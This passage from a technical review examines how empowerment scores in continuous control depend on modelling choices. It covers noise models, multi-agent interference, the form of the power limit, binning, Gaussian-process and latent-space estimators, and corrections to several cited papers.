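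Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, made the noise in the linear model depend on the state, which allowed them to study continuous worlds with more than one agent. From each starting state, they simulate many action sequences and record the resulting readings. They then compute the covariances between all the actions and readings. A linear fit to these data gives the matrix from actions to readings, and whatever the fit doesn't explain counts as noise. The usual whitening and water-filling follow. (The printed equations interchange the covariances of the actions and the readings, so anyone implementing the method should use the standard formulas for linear regression.)

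Their world is a flat surface with two round agents, each with a radius of 15 centimetres. Once a second, an agent turns by up to 45 degrees either way and then accelerates in its new direction. It can't choose to brake or stand still. If two agents overlap, an elastic force pushes them apart. The first agent starts from various positions, heading north-east, and the second always starts from the same place, heading south-west. Salge and colleagues compared three versions of the second agent:

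- an unpredictable one, which turns at random every second
- a predictable one, which always goes straight on
- an immovable one, which stays where it is and acts as an obstacle

They computed the first agent's empowerment over four steps, using its final position and velocity as the readings. Five possible turns per step gave 625 sequences, and they simulated each ten times. Empowerment was the same everywhere the agents could not meet. Where a collision was possible but not certain, empowerment fell substantially if the second agent was unpredictable, but only slightly if it was predictable or immovable.

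The first agent then moved by choosing, at each step, the turn that led to the highest empowerment. It ran into the predictable agent from most starting points, but into the unpredictable one from only three, so it was avoiding uncertainty rather than collisions themselves. In some positions where the agents already overlapped, the first agent even had more empowerment than on open ground, because the elastic force gave it extra speed that it could partly steer. Salge and colleagues compare this to riding a bicycle down a hill. They add that the agent would avoid all collisions if they damaged the motors.

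The result depends on whether the agent's model can predict the neighbour's movements, not on whether those movements follow a fixed plan. If the agent learned to predict its neighbour, the noise would shrink and the agent's empowerment would rise, although nothing in the world had changed. Salge and colleagues suggest that this creates a conflict, because an agent does better in the short term to keep away from an unfamiliar neighbour but may gain in the long term by getting to know it.

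In the predictable and immovable cases, each action sequence always has the same result, so there is no real noise, and Salge and colleagues don't mention adding any. The finite scores apparently come from errors in the linear fit, which is a weakness of the method. For example, an agent on open ground travels less far forward if it turns, and turning left shortens the distance as much as turning right. A straight line can't represent this relation, so the fit treats the variation in forward distance as noise, although the agent fully controls it.

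The method also averages its noise estimate over all the action sequences from a given state, so it assigns the same noise to sequences that turn safely away from the neighbour and sequences that head towards it. In reality, the agent could choose the sequences with predictable results. The drop in empowerment near an unpredictable neighbour is a reasonable finding, but the method may exaggerate its size.

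### Disturbances that an agent could correct

In these simulations, the first agent commits to four turns in advance. It can't swerve when it sees its neighbour coming, so everything the neighbour does during those four seconds is noise. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, argue that open-loop empowerment, which fixes actions in advance in this way, underestimates an agent's control whenever the agent could correct a disturbance. They propose a measure in which each hypothetical action may depend on what the agent has observed so far.

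The main example is a narrow bridge on a grid, with water on both sides and open ground at the far end. With some probability, wind moves the agent to a random neighbouring square instead of the one it chose, and an agent that falls into the water has zero empowerment from then on. Open-loop empowerment falls towards the middle of the bridge because many fixed action sequences end in the water, so an agent that follows it stays on the near side. The new measure rises steadily across the bridge because an agent that has drifted to one side can step back. The two measures are identical without wind, and the gap between them widens as the wind gets stronger.

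What should count as noise depends on whether the agent can react to what it observes. An agent that observes its state as it moves can compensate for a gust of wind early in the horizon, but not for one just before the end, and it can't remove the error in the final sensor reading. A model that adds up all the process noise over the horizon is therefore correct for an agent that acts without feedback, but it underestimates the empowerment of an agent that reacts.

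The new measure can also overstate an agent's influence, because it counts all the information that the actions and the intermediate observations together provide about the final reading. Suppose a coin toss in the first step decides the final reading, and the agent sees the coin but can't affect it. The observation predicts the final reading perfectly, so the measure is 1 bit, although the agent has no influence. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their formula includes the influence of process noise, and they describe a variant that would leave it out. They chose the first formula because an extension of a standard algorithm can compute it. They have applied it only to discrete worlds and leave continuous ones to future work.

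### Other agents' actions as interference

Salge and colleagues had to simulate the second agent to find out how much noise it caused, whereas Shah and colleagues calculate the noise from the other agents' power limits. In their model, each agent's actions send a signal to its own future sensor reading. If the agents can push each other, the other agents' actions interfere with that reading. An agent's noise covariance is the covariance of its own sensor noise plus the action covariance of each other agent, multiplied by the gains from the other agent's actions to the first agent's reading.

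The best action distribution for one agent then depends on the distributions of the others. The algorithm applies water-filling to each agent in turn, holding the others fixed, and repeats until the distributions stop changing. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its empowerment by changing only its own distribution.

For two agents with one action and one reading each, the capacity of the first is

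½ log₂(1 + g²P₁/(h²P₂ + Z)),

where g is the gain from its own action and h the gain from the other agent's. Let g be 1, h be 0.5 and Z be 0.01 for both agents. If both power limits are 1, each agent has 1.14 bits. If both limits rise to 100, each has 1.16 bits, which is also the ceiling. If only the first agent's limit rises to 100, its score increases to 4.30 bits and the other's falls to 0.03. More power for everyone is therefore almost useless here, while more power for one agent comes at the other's expense.

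Shah and colleagues tested the model on two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent controls the torque at its own hinge and reads only its own angle. The horizon is 1.3 seconds. They varied each agent's maximum torque and counted a pendulum as upright if it ended within 1 radian of the vertical.

When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing up and stay up, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When the two had similar strength, both could reach the top together, though each usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent. Neither agent reached the top alone with a maximum torque below about 0.5. In other runs, the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand pendulum then reached the top over a much wider range of torques, including some too weak for it to get there alone, and a stronger helper widened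 this range further.

As in the earlier single-pendulum experiments, the torque limit also determines what the machine can physically do, so the experiment doesn't separate the mechanical effect of the torque from the effect of interference on the scores. Runs in which the scores ignored the interference could separate the two effects.

The interference is also hypothetical. To compute the scores, the model assumes that the other agent acts at random, with as much power as its budget allows. To choose an action, it assumes that the other agent does nothing. In fact, the other agent follows its own rule for choosing torques. Even a helper counts as a source of noise in the score of the agent it helps. For Salge and colleagues, a predictable neighbour caused no noise, whereas here the amount of noise depends on how strongly the neighbour could push, regardless of how predictable it is.

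In a larger test, Shah and colleagues simulated a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn towards the average heading of their neighbours. Without further control, the whole flock soon flies in one direction, and the agents' average empowerment falls as they lose control of their own headings. When each agent also steers to maximise its own empowerment, the average stays much higher, and the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions. Agents in this flock interfere almost entirely with those near them, and the average coupling between two agents is about 700 times weaker in the second-nearest of four distance ranges than in the nearest.

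Shah and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, whose simulated agents tried to keep as many different future views open as possible. Those agents flew close together in the same direction. The two objectives are similar, but Charlesworth and Turner's agents saw their neighbours through a simple retina and chose from a short list of actions, while Shah and colleagues' agents sense only their own heading and control it continuously. Shah and colleagues conclude that the choice of sensor matters, but the models differ in too many other ways to show that the sensor alone caused the difference in behaviour.

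## How the limit on actions is drawn

So far, the power limit P has mostly capped the mean square of the whole list of control values, which lets an agent put its power into whichever motor or moment has the most effect. Few machines can do this, because each motor has a fixed maximum torque, no matter how little the agent uses it or the other motors. Changing the kind of limit can reverse which of two states has higher empowerment, even if the gains and the noise stay the same.

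### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | What it restricts | A machine it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean power | The mean square of all control values together | Several motors on one power supply |
| Separate mean power | The mean square of each control value | Motors that each overheat on their own |
| Hard bound | The largest size of each control value | A motor with a maximum torque, or a servo with end stops |
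| Charge for energy | Nothing, but using energy lowers the score | A vehicle that can always buy more fuel |

A limit on the mean square action suits electric motors, because torque is roughly proportional to current and the heat in the windings is proportional to the square of the current. The mean square torque therefore indicates how hot the motor will run.

The limit on pooled mean power applies to an average over the hypothetical action distribution, so a single action sequence may exceed it. This does not quite describe a battery, which can never deliver more energy than it holds. A hard bound on the sum of the squared actions would describe a battery better, but it makes the capacity much harder to compute.

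With a charge for energy, the agent maximises its bits minus a price times the power it uses. Water-filling still applies, but the price now fixes the water level, at 0.72 divided by the price, and the amount of water differs from state to state. Take the trolley with gains 2 and 0 and the cart with gains 1 and 1, with a noise variance of 1 and a price of 0.1 bits per unit of power. The cart uses 12.4 units and gets 2.85 bits, while the trolley uses 7.0 units and gets 2.43. After paying for the power, the trolley is ahead by 1.73 bits to 1.61. The cart overtakes it when the price falls below about 0.08. (Dividing the bits by the energy, instead of subtracting a charge, gives a different measure again.)

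The cost need not grow with the square of the action. *On Properties of the Support of Capacity-Achieving Distributions* (2016) proves that, for a linear channel with Gaussian noise, the best distribution of actions has a finite range if the cost grows faster than the square and an infinite range if it grows more slowly. A rocket thruster burns fuel roughly in proportion to its thrust, so if a modeller caps only its mean fuel use, the best distribution will include arbitrarily strong thrusts.

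### Shared and separate budgets

Suppose each vehicle has two motors, one for each direction, and a total power of 5. On the trolley, the sideways motor has no effect. If the motors share the total, the agent gives all 5 to the other motor, but if each motor has a separate limit of 2.5, the agent can give it only 2.5.

| Budget | Trolley (2, 0) | Cart (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in total, pooled | 2.20 bits | 1.81 bits |
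| 2.5 for each motor | 1.73 bits | 1.81 bits |

The cart scores the same with two equal separate budgets as with a pooled one, because water-filling splits its pooled power evenly. With separate budgets, the cart overtakes the trolley at a total power of 4, instead of 12 with a pooled budget. Between these values, the cart scores higher if the budgets are separate, and the trolley scores higher if the motors can share power.

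A channel in the water-filling calculation may combine several motors, so giving each motor its own budget differs from giving each channel its own. In the earlier example with two levers and a total power of 2.75, water-filling gave the two channels unequal shares, but each lever had a mean square of 1.375. Separate budgets of 1.375 for the levers would therefore leave the score at 2 bits, whereas splitting the power evenly between the channels lowered it.

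Gaussian actions remain the best choice with separate mean-power budgets, because a Gaussian has the largest entropy for any given covariance. There is no general formula for the best covariance, and Dytso and colleagues noted in 2017 that researchers had solved only special cases. A computer can still find the best covariance for a particular matrix, because the capacity is a concave function of the covariance, which means any local maximum is also the global maximum.

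### Why most researchers use mean power

When the limit is on pooled mean power, a singular value decomposition and water-filling give the linear model's exact capacity in a fraction of a second. In their 2013 review, Salge and colleagues say they chose this quadratic limit only for that reason, and that other limits would probably suit a real robot better. They call it "much more natural" to limit a robot arm's acceleration to an interval, such as −4 to +10 metres per second squared. However, they knew of no method for directly computing the capacity under such a limit with several actions, several readings and correlated noise.

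Gaussian actions are not confined to such intervals. The magnitude of a zero-mean Gaussian control value exceeds its root mean square 32% of the time and twice that value 4.6% of the time. In the pendulum controller of Salge and colleagues, the motor's maximum force is the square root of one step's share of the power limit P. If the power is spread evenly over the steps, nearly a third of the hypothetical pushes used to compute empowerment are stronger than the motor can produce.

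*Gaussian Identification in MIMO Channels* (Salariseddigh and Deppe, 2026) explains that a hard bound rules out Gaussian inputs, which have no largest value, so the covariance no longer determines the capacity and one has to search over whole distributions.

### Hard bounds on a single action

For one action and one reading, this search has a reliable solution. Smith's finite distribution is also unique and symmetric. The bound is half the length of the interval of allowed actions. In 1971, Smith could show only for bounds below 0.1 noise standard deviations that the two extreme values alone are best. Liu and colleagues found that doing nothing becomes a third option at a bound of 1.666 and splits into a weak push in either direction at 2.907. At 4.021, doing nothing returns as a fifth option.

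An earlier paper had put the split at 2.786, and some later papers repeated that value. *On the Evolution of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support* corrected it numerically, and Liu and colleagues then confirmed the correction to within a ten-billionth, using computer arithmetic that tracks rounding errors. The proof for the first two changes took about 131 hours of processor time, but an ordinary calculation of a single capacity is much quicker.

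Such calculations rely on a test for whether a distribution over actions is optimal. The test computes, for each allowed action, the relative entropy between the readings that action produces and the readings the whole distribution produces, which measures how recognisable the action is. The distribution is optimal if no allowed action has a relative entropy above the distribution's mutual information. Otherwise, the capacity lies between the mutual information and the largest relative entropy, so a program can keep adjusting the actions and their probabilities until the two numbers are close enough.

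*The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel* (2019) also narrows the search by proving an upper bound on the number of actions to try. Smith's numerical procedure assumed that new values always appear at zero, one at a time. *On the Evolution of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support* proves that, for any small change in the amplitude limit, the number of values changes by at most one and only at zero. It is still unknown whether the number can fall as the limit increases.

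The table below compares scores under a hard bound of A and a mean-square limit of A squared, with the gain and noise variance both set to 1. The hard-bound scores for A of 1.8 and above are from Liu and colleagues.

| A | Mean-power limit | Hard bound | Best actions under the hard bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.68 bits | 0.64 bits | ±1.25 |
| 1.8 | 1.04 bits | 0.87 bits | ±1.8 and 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.43 bits | 1.12 bits | ±2.5 and 0 |
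| 3.2 | 1.75 bits | 1.33 bits | ±3.2 and ±0.68 |
| 3.9 | 2.01 bits | 1.51 bits | ±3.9 and ±1.17 |

The two limits give nearly the same score when A is small. As A grows, the gap between the scores approaches 1.05 bits. An agent with two usable directions can lose this amount in each, but it loses little in a direction whose whole range is only a few noise widths.

This difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and each vehicle's motors are limited to 1.25 units, either as a root mean square or as a hard maximum.

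| Limit on each motor | Trolley (2, 0) | Cart (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square of 1.25 | 1.43 bits | 1.36 bits |
| Maximum of 1.25 | 1.12 bits | 1.27 bits |

The trolley benefits from rare pushes well beyond 1.25, which the hard maximum rules out. The cart loses less because, at this strength, using full force in either direction works almost as well.

Many real motors have both a maximum torque and a lower average torque that they can sustain without overheating. Salariseddigh and Deppe, reviewing earlier work, note that a combined limit also leads to finitely many amplitudes. When the average limit is tiny compared with the peak, a case described in *On the Capacity of Vector Gaussian Channels With Bounded Inputs* (2014), a nearly optimal agent does nothing most of the time and occasionally uses full force.

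### Hard bounds in several directions

The capacity is the sum of the one-dimensional capacities if each motor has its own hard bound and affects only its own reading, and the noise is independent across readings. This rule gives the scores for the cart. In general, though, each motor affects several readings, and a motor that acts in several time steps contributes several control values.

Dytso and colleagues (2017) simplify this by noting that the capacity depends on the actions only through the set of noiseless outcomes they can produce. A pendulum's state consists of an angle and a speed, so even with 500 control values, each with a hard bound, its reachable set in the linear model is a polygon. The problem is then to find the best distribution of outcomes within this polygon. Whitening also handles correlated noise, because it only changes the polygon's shape.

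When the polygon is small compared with the noise, the agent scores highest by alternating between the two outcomes farthest from the centre. The score is then about 0.72 times the square of their distance from the centre, measured in noise standard deviations. When the polygon is large, its area determines the ranking. The distance and the area replace the largest gain and the product of the gains, respectively.

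Salge and colleagues questioned the Gaussian limit partly because of the reversal they had seen in the pendulum. But the Gaussian limit doesn't cause the reversal in the coarse three-step model of the pendulum, because the order still reverses when all three pushes have the same hard bound. Per unit of push, the farthest outcome is 5.7 units from the centre in the upright position and 4.1 in the hanging one, so the upright position scores higher at low force. The reachable areas are 9.3 and 12.1, so the hanging position scores higher at high force, by up to 0.37 bits. With a limit on mean power instead, its lead approached half a bit.

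Between these two extremes, researchers know the best distribution in only a few cases. One is a hard bound on the sum of the squared actions when all the gains are equal. The reachable set is then a ball, and the best outcomes lie on finitely many concentric shells, each covered evenly. *The Capacity of the Amplitude-Constrained Vector Gaussian Channel* (Favano, Ferrari and colleagues, 2021) computes the capacity in this case with two nested loops. The inner loop adjusts the probabilities of the shells, and the outer one adjusts their radii and adds a new shell at the centre when needed. It stops when the upper and lower bounds on the capacity meet. In two dimensions, Liu and colleagues proved that a single circle is best up to a radius of 2.453 noise standard deviations. Above that radius, the best distribution also includes a point at the centre, which becomes a second ring at 3.420.

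With two unequal gains, the same bound produces an ellipse. *On 2×2 MIMO Gaussian Channels with a Small Discrete-Time Peak-Power Constraint* (Dytso, Barletta and Kramer, 2024) describes the capacity of this channel as unknown in general. For small ellipses, it gives the exact condition under which the agent should use only the two ends of the long axis. If the long half-axis is 1.41 noise standard deviations, the condition holds as long as the short one is below about 0.53. With a mean-power limit, water-filling would leave the weak direction unused until its half-axis reached 0.82, so a hard bound can bring a second direction into use earlier. Dytso and colleagues also tried to compute the best four-point distributions, but numerical instability prevented them from getting reliable results.

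For other shapes, there are upper and lower bounds. The 2017 paper by Dytso and colleagues covers any convex set of actions. It shows that if each motor affects only its own reading, a grid of evenly spaced actions comes within 1.64 bits per dimension of the capacity. This guarantee is useful for designing radio links but too loose to rank the two positions of the pendulum, which differ by half a bit or less. *The Capacity of Fading Vector Gaussian Channels Under Amplitude Constraints* treats limits on subsets of antennas, which would correspond to groups of motors that share a supply. *Volume-Based Lower Bounds to the Capacity of the Gaussian Channel* (2025) still calls exact evaluation "notoriously difficult" and argues for simple lower bounds.

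A modeller who needs only a score, not a formula, can estimate it numerically. *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025) uses a neural network to learn good input distributions for channels with two inputs, including one with an elliptical limit. A modeller can also lay a fine grid over the reachable set and optimise the probabilities of its points with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard method for discrete channels. With either method, the relative-entropy test gives an upper bound on the capacity and so limits the error. The grid is practical with two readings, but its size grows exponentially with the number of readings.

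Jung and colleagues had already in effect used a hard bound, because their agents choose from a short list of control values and cannot exceed the largest. Their method also follows each action sequence through the full equations of motion. However, the computation required grows quickly with the number of sequences, and Salge and colleagues note that all the applications had to be computed in advance.

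### Finer time steps

When a simulation divides time into steps, the effect of a limit on the control values can depend on how short the steps are. Suppose a cart starts at rest, the agent controls its acceleration for one second, and the only reading is the final speed, with a noise variance of 0.01. With n steps, each acceleration lasts 1/n seconds. The table gives the empowerment under three limits. In the last column, each control value is an instantaneous kick that changes the speed by that value, however short the step is.

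| Steps | Sum of mean squares fixed at 1 | Mean square of 1 for each acceleration | Mean square of 1 for each kick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 bits | 3.33 bits | 3.33 bits |
| 10 | 1.73 bits | 3.33 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 100 | 0.50 bits | 3.33 bits | 9.97 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.07 bits | 3.33 bits | 13.29 bits |

If each kick has a fixed power limit, every new step gives the agent more total power, and the score grows without limit. Fixing the sum of the accelerations' mean squares instead makes the score shrink as steps are added. A hundred equal accelerations with a total mean square of 1 are each a tenth as strong as a single acceleration with the same total, so together they change the speed only a tenth as much. The score converges if the limit applies to the squared acceleration times its duration, summed over the window. In the middle column, this sum is always 1.

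In their 2017 work on continuous time, Tiomkin and colleagues use a budget of this kind, which limits the integral of the mean square control signal over the whole horizon. They mention in a footnote that one could cap the power at each moment instead. If the horizon is halved, a fixed total lets the agent use twice the average power, whereas a cap at each moment halves the total it can use.

Tiomkin and colleagues conclude that empowerment falls to zero in proportion to the horizon as the horizon shrinks. This is correct if power is capped at each moment, but apparently not if the total over the window is fixed, as in their own problem. If a total of P is spread over a window of length T, the control signal has a typical strength of √(P/T) and moves a directly controlled variable by about √(PT), which gives a variance of PT. The noise variance in their model is also proportional to T, so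 the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same however short the window is. Their calculation treats the shape of the control signal as fixed, but their constraint requires the signal to get stronger as the window gets shorter. Empowerment does fall to zero if the sensor noise has the same variance at every horizon, as in their later pendulum model.

### Where the linear model stops holding

In the linear model, the limit on actions must also keep the hypothetical actions small enough for the matrix of gains to be accurate. Neither Salge and colleagues nor Tiomkin and colleagues say how small they must be.

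The pull of gravity on a pendulum, for example, is proportional to the sine of the angle from the vertical, which the linear model replaces with the angle itself. The error is 1% at 14 degrees, 5% at about 32 and 10% at 45.

A hard bound on actions makes it easy to check how far outcomes can differ from the linear prediction, because the modeller can simulate the strongest allowed pushes with the full equations of motion. If no push takes the pendulum beyond 14 degrees, the linear model's error in the pull of gravity never exceeds 1%. Gaussian actions have no strongest push to test. If the final angle has a standard deviation of 14 degrees, nearly a third of the hypothetical outcomes lie beyond 14 degrees and about 5% beyond 28.

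The motor's real limit, P, may therefore be too large for the linear model. If the modeller lowers P to stay within the linear range, the score is for a weaker motor than the real one. Lowering the noise variance, N, by the same factor restores the ratio of P to N, but then the model assumes a more accurate sensor than the real one. A modeller who wants to keep both real values has to simulate the large pushes.

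## Resolution set by bins, sampling and learned models

Simulating large pushes through the full equations of motion gives one outcome for each action sequence. A program then needs a rule for when two outcomes count as different. In the linear model, the noise variance sets this rule and appears in the formula. In programs that work from simulations or data, the rule may be set by the width of a bin, a small number added inside a loop, or the output of a neural network, and someone who sees only the final landscape may not know the rule exists.

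### Bins

The simplest rule is to divide a continuous reading into bins and treat each bin as a grid square. Suppose an agent on a line can move up to 0.2 in either direction, and a program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5, the agent can end anywhere between 1.3 and 1.7, which rounds to 1 or 2, so it has two outcomes and 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0, it can end between 0.8 and 1.2, which always rounds to 1, so it has zero. The agent can move equally far from both positions, so the difference comes only from where the bin edges fall. An agent that maximised this score would go to the nearest bin edge and stay there.

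Narrower bins make the artefact smaller:

| Bin width | Bins within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 bit |
| 0.15 | 3 or 4 | 1.58 or 2 bits |
| 0.03 | 14 or 15 | 3.81 or 3.91 bits |
| 0.003 | 134 or 135 | 7.07 or 7.08 bits |

The width of the bins sets the resolution in the same way as noise. Halving the width raises the score by about 1 bit, as does halving the standard deviation of the noise. The position of the bin edges is a second arbitrary choice, which Gaussian noise doesn't require.

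Salge and colleagues mention such artefacts in their 2012 paper, but they consider the computing time for large numbers of bins a bigger drawback. They recommend bins that each contain about the same number of samples. Such bins are narrower where the data are denser, so the resolution depends on which states the program sampled.

Salge and colleagues also compared one-step landscapes of the pendulum using 36 angle bins of 10 degrees each and different numbers of speed bins. When they ignored the speed, the landscape was little more than a sine wave. Two speed bins, one for each direction of swing, added some structure. With 20 speed bins, the landscape resembled the one from Jung and colleagues' method, which uses Gaussian noise instead of bins. Salge and colleagues take this as a sign that the Gaussian method is the most accurate. But that method also assumes a resolution, so the agreement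 may only mean that the two resolutions were similar.

With two speed bins, the sensor reports only which way the pendulum is swinging. A push can change this reading only if the pendulum is moving slowly enough for the push to reverse it. Slow states therefore get extra empowerment, even though a push changes the speed by the same amount in slow and fast states.

Some sensors do have bins. A rotary encoder with 36 positions per turn reports no change until the shaft passes the next mark, so an agent close to a mark can produce a detectable change with a smaller push. The higher score at the edge is then correct. Salge and colleagues note that if the sensors quantise their readings, a calculation with bins may be closer to the true empowerment than one that treats the readings as continuous. This requires the bins in the program to have the same edges as those in the sensor.

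### Gaussian noise around simulated outcomes

Jung and colleagues avoid bins by surrounding each simulated outcome with a Gaussian. Their method for scoring a state is as follows.

1. List every possible sequence of actions over the horizon.
2. Simulate each sequence and centre a Gaussian on the state where it ends.
3. Draw 200 random readings from each Gaussian, and compute the probability density of every reading under every sequence's Gaussian.
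4. Use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the probabilities of the sequences that maximise the mutual information.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts by giving all sequences the same probability. For each sequence it computes d, the average logarithm of the ratio between a reading's probability under that sequence and its probability under the current mixture of all sequences. This is the relative entropy from the optimality test for bounded actions. The algorithm multiplies each sequence's probability by e to the power d, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats. The average of d, weighted by the probabilities, is the current estimate of empowerment. Jung and colleagues stop when this estimate changes by less than 0.00001, or after 150 rounds.

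For the agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same outcome, each action starts with a probability of 0.01. The last action's outcome is 100 times as probable under that action as under the mixture, so the action's weight rises from 0.01 to 1. The other 99 weights each rise by a factor of 100/99 and add up to 1. Rescaling then gives the last action a probability of one half, so the algorithm reaches the right answer in one round. It needs more rounds if the Gaussians overlap.

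The width of the Gaussians is the artificial noise. The variance of 0.01 for the pendulum and the acrobot corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.7 degrees in each angle and 0.1 radians per second in each speed. The variance of 0.001 for the bicycle corresponds to standard deviations of 1.8 degrees and 0.03 radians per second, and the bicycle counts as fallen when it leans more than 12 degrees.

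The pendulum's motor has five settings, 2.5 newton metres apart, and each push lasts 0.2 seconds. Ignoring gravity and friction, turning one push up by one setting changes the final speed by 0.5 radians per second, or five standard deviations of this noise, which is easy to detect. Turning the first push down by one setting and the second up by one leaves the final speed the same and changes the angle by 0.1 radians, or one standard deviation, which is hard to detect. So the score depends mostly on how much the agent pushes and only partly on when. If the noise variance were 0.0001, the change in timing would shift the angle by ten standard deviations and count fully toward the score.

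Jung and colleagues report no results for other variances on the same task, but they note that the variance can be too large as well as too small. When it is too large, the outcomes blur together and the score can't distinguish the effects of different actions. Only a limited range of noise levels separates the states well. Suppose an agent has five actions, whose outcomes lie 1 unit apart in state X and 2 units apart in state Y.

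| Noise standard deviation | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 1 | 0.94 bits | about 1.5 bits |
| 10 | 0.03 bits | 0.11 bits |

The random readings in step 3 are another source of error. In one test, the bicycle started vertical and stayed up with a roll rate of 20 degrees per second to one side, but fell with the same rate to the other side. By symmetry, the results should have been the same. When Jung and colleagues repeated the test with more readings, the bicycle stayed up in both cases.

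### A variance learned from experience

In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues no longer gave the agent the pendulum's equations of motion. The agent learned to predict the effects of its actions with Gaussian processes, a regression method that gives both a mean and a variance for each prediction. The pendulum needs ten of them, one for each combination of two state variables and five actions. The predicted variance now sets the width of the Gaussians. (Jung and colleagues keep the settings of the first experiment but don't say whether these include the artificial noise.)

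The variance of a Gaussian process also reflects a lack of data, so the empowerment score now depends partly on how much the agent has learned. In an unfamiliar part of the state space, the predicted outcomes overlap and empowerment is low, and it rises as the agent learns. The simulated pendulum is deterministic, so with enough data the variance should shrink towards zero. Unless the program adds some other noise, every state then approaches the maximum score, and scores from a perfect model could not be used to compare states.

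The method also understates the model's uncertainty. To predict three steps ahead, the program feeds each mean prediction into the next step and keeps only the variance of the last one. If each step adds an equal, independent error and earlier errors carry over unchanged, the correct variance is three times as large. At a high signal-to-noise ratio, the omission then adds 0.79 bits of empowerment per direction, although Jung and colleagues consider the error negligible over such short horizons. Gravity amplifies early errors near the top, so the omission is larger there and probably favours the upright position.

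An agent that followed this score alone would tend to avoid states it knew little about. To encourage exploration, Jung and colleagues move the score towards the maximum, 6.97 bits for the pendulum, in proportion to the uncertainty about the step that leads to the state. At maximum uncertainty, the state gets the maximum score whatever its dynamics. The adjusted score therefore measures curiosity as well as empowerment. With this score, the agent settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps, while RMAX, a standard algorithm that explores a grid cell by cell, needed 23 episodes with the coarsest grid and 165 with the finest.

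Sampling can also distort the gains in the linear model. Salge and colleagues estimated the pendulum's matrix T by linear regression on 625 simulated runs from each state. When the pushes covered a regular grid of strengths, the empowerment landscape closely matched the one from the equations. With 625 random combinations of pushes, the landscape was so rough that the pendulum left the bottom but usually failed to settle at the top.

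The printed regression formula has no constant term, which may explain the roughness. The pushes on the regular grid average exactly zero, so the angle the pendulum would reach without any push doesn't affect the fit. Random pushes average only approximately zero, so the formula attributes part of that angle to the pushes. For a pendulum hanging at rest, π radians from the top, the typical error in the entries for the angle would be about 1.4, roughly as large as the largest entries. If the program used the formula as printed, adding a constant term would have removed most of the roughness.

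### Noise in a learned latent space

Adding the same noise to every pixel of a camera image would be a poor model of which situations an agent can tell apart. *Latent-GCE*, the method in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, therefore first compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent vector. One neural network encodes observations as latent vectors, and another does the same for action sequences. A third produces a matrix G for each starting state. Multiplying an action sequence's latent vector by G predicts the latent vector of the final observation. The method then adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to this prediction and finds the channel capacity by water-filling.

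The noise has a fixed size, but the scale of the latent space can vary. If the observation encoder multiplies all its outputs by k, the gains in G grow by the same factor, and the capacity of one channel rises from ½ log₂(1 + g²P) to ½ log₂(1 + k²g²P). At a high signal-to-noise ratio, the difference is log₂ k bits for each active dimension. With g²P = 100 and k = 10, the capacity rises from 3.33 to 6.64 bits, although the images contain the same information. The paper's formula omits the square on the gain, so the increase would be only half as large using the formula as printed.

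Whether anything prevents such stretching depends on the task. For the pendulum and other tasks in which the program reads the state directly, the encoders leave their inputs unchanged, so the units of the state fix the scale. For the pendulum with images and for a simulated one-legged hopper, neural networks do the encoding, and the training objective penalises errors in reconstructing observations and actions from their latent vectors and errors in predicting the final latent vector. The reconstruction penalty doesn't fix the scale, because the decoder can undo any stretching. The prediction penalty favours shrinking, since halving all the latent observations cuts the squared prediction error to a quarter. The scale therefore depends on details such as the networks' initial weights and how long training lasts. The scale of the latent actions is also free, and P limits the power of these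 latent actions.

In *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, which presents an earlier version of the method, Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019) penalize any latent vector whose squared length differs from its number of coordinates. They say this stops the vectors from shrinking and makes scores comparable across trials and even across environments. When a vector meets the constraint, its average squared coordinate is 1, the same as the noise variance. But the scale is still arbitrary, because doubling the number of coordinates allows vectors √2 times as long, which can add half a bit per active dimension. The penalty also restricts only the vectors' distance from the origin, so they could all have the right length and still lie close together.

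Multiplying the whole latent space by a constant has the same effect as changing the ratio of P to N, so it can change the order of states. Uneven stretching can change the order even at a high signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose an agent moves along a line, and the encoder spreads the right half four times as widely as the left. Away from the boundary, every position on the right then scores 2 bits more than a position on the left, because the encoder acts like a sensor that is four times as accurate on the right.

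*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* shows only normalised landscapes, which look the same whether the scores differ by a tenth of a bit or by ten bits. The paper also compares the stability of several methods by training each with ten random seeds and dividing the standard deviation of the average score by its mean, because the methods' outputs are on different scales. This ratio still depends on scale. If a method has a mean of 2 bits and a standard deviation of 0.2 bits, the ratio is 10%. Stretching two active dimensions by a factor of 16 each adds 8 bits to every score and reduces the ratio to 2%, without making training more consistent.

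Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, remove the dependence on the latent scale by measuring the noise in the same space. They assess world models, which are neural networks that predict the results of actions so that a planner can choose among them. Their version of empowerment is

½ ln det(I + E⁻¹S),

where S is the covariance of the changes that different actions cause in the final latent vector, and E is the covariance of the model's prediction errors. Stretching the latent space multiplies both S and E by k², which cancels. So does any other invertible linear change of coordinates.

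The model's accuracy now sets the resolution. Halving the model's prediction errors raises the score by up to 1 bit per dimension, even though the agent's influence on the world is the same. This suits Wu and colleagues, who want to know whether a model is good enough for planning, but the score is a poor measure of an agent's power. They measure prediction errors over the same horizon as the effects of the actions, which avoids the understated variance in Jung and colleagues' three-step predictions.

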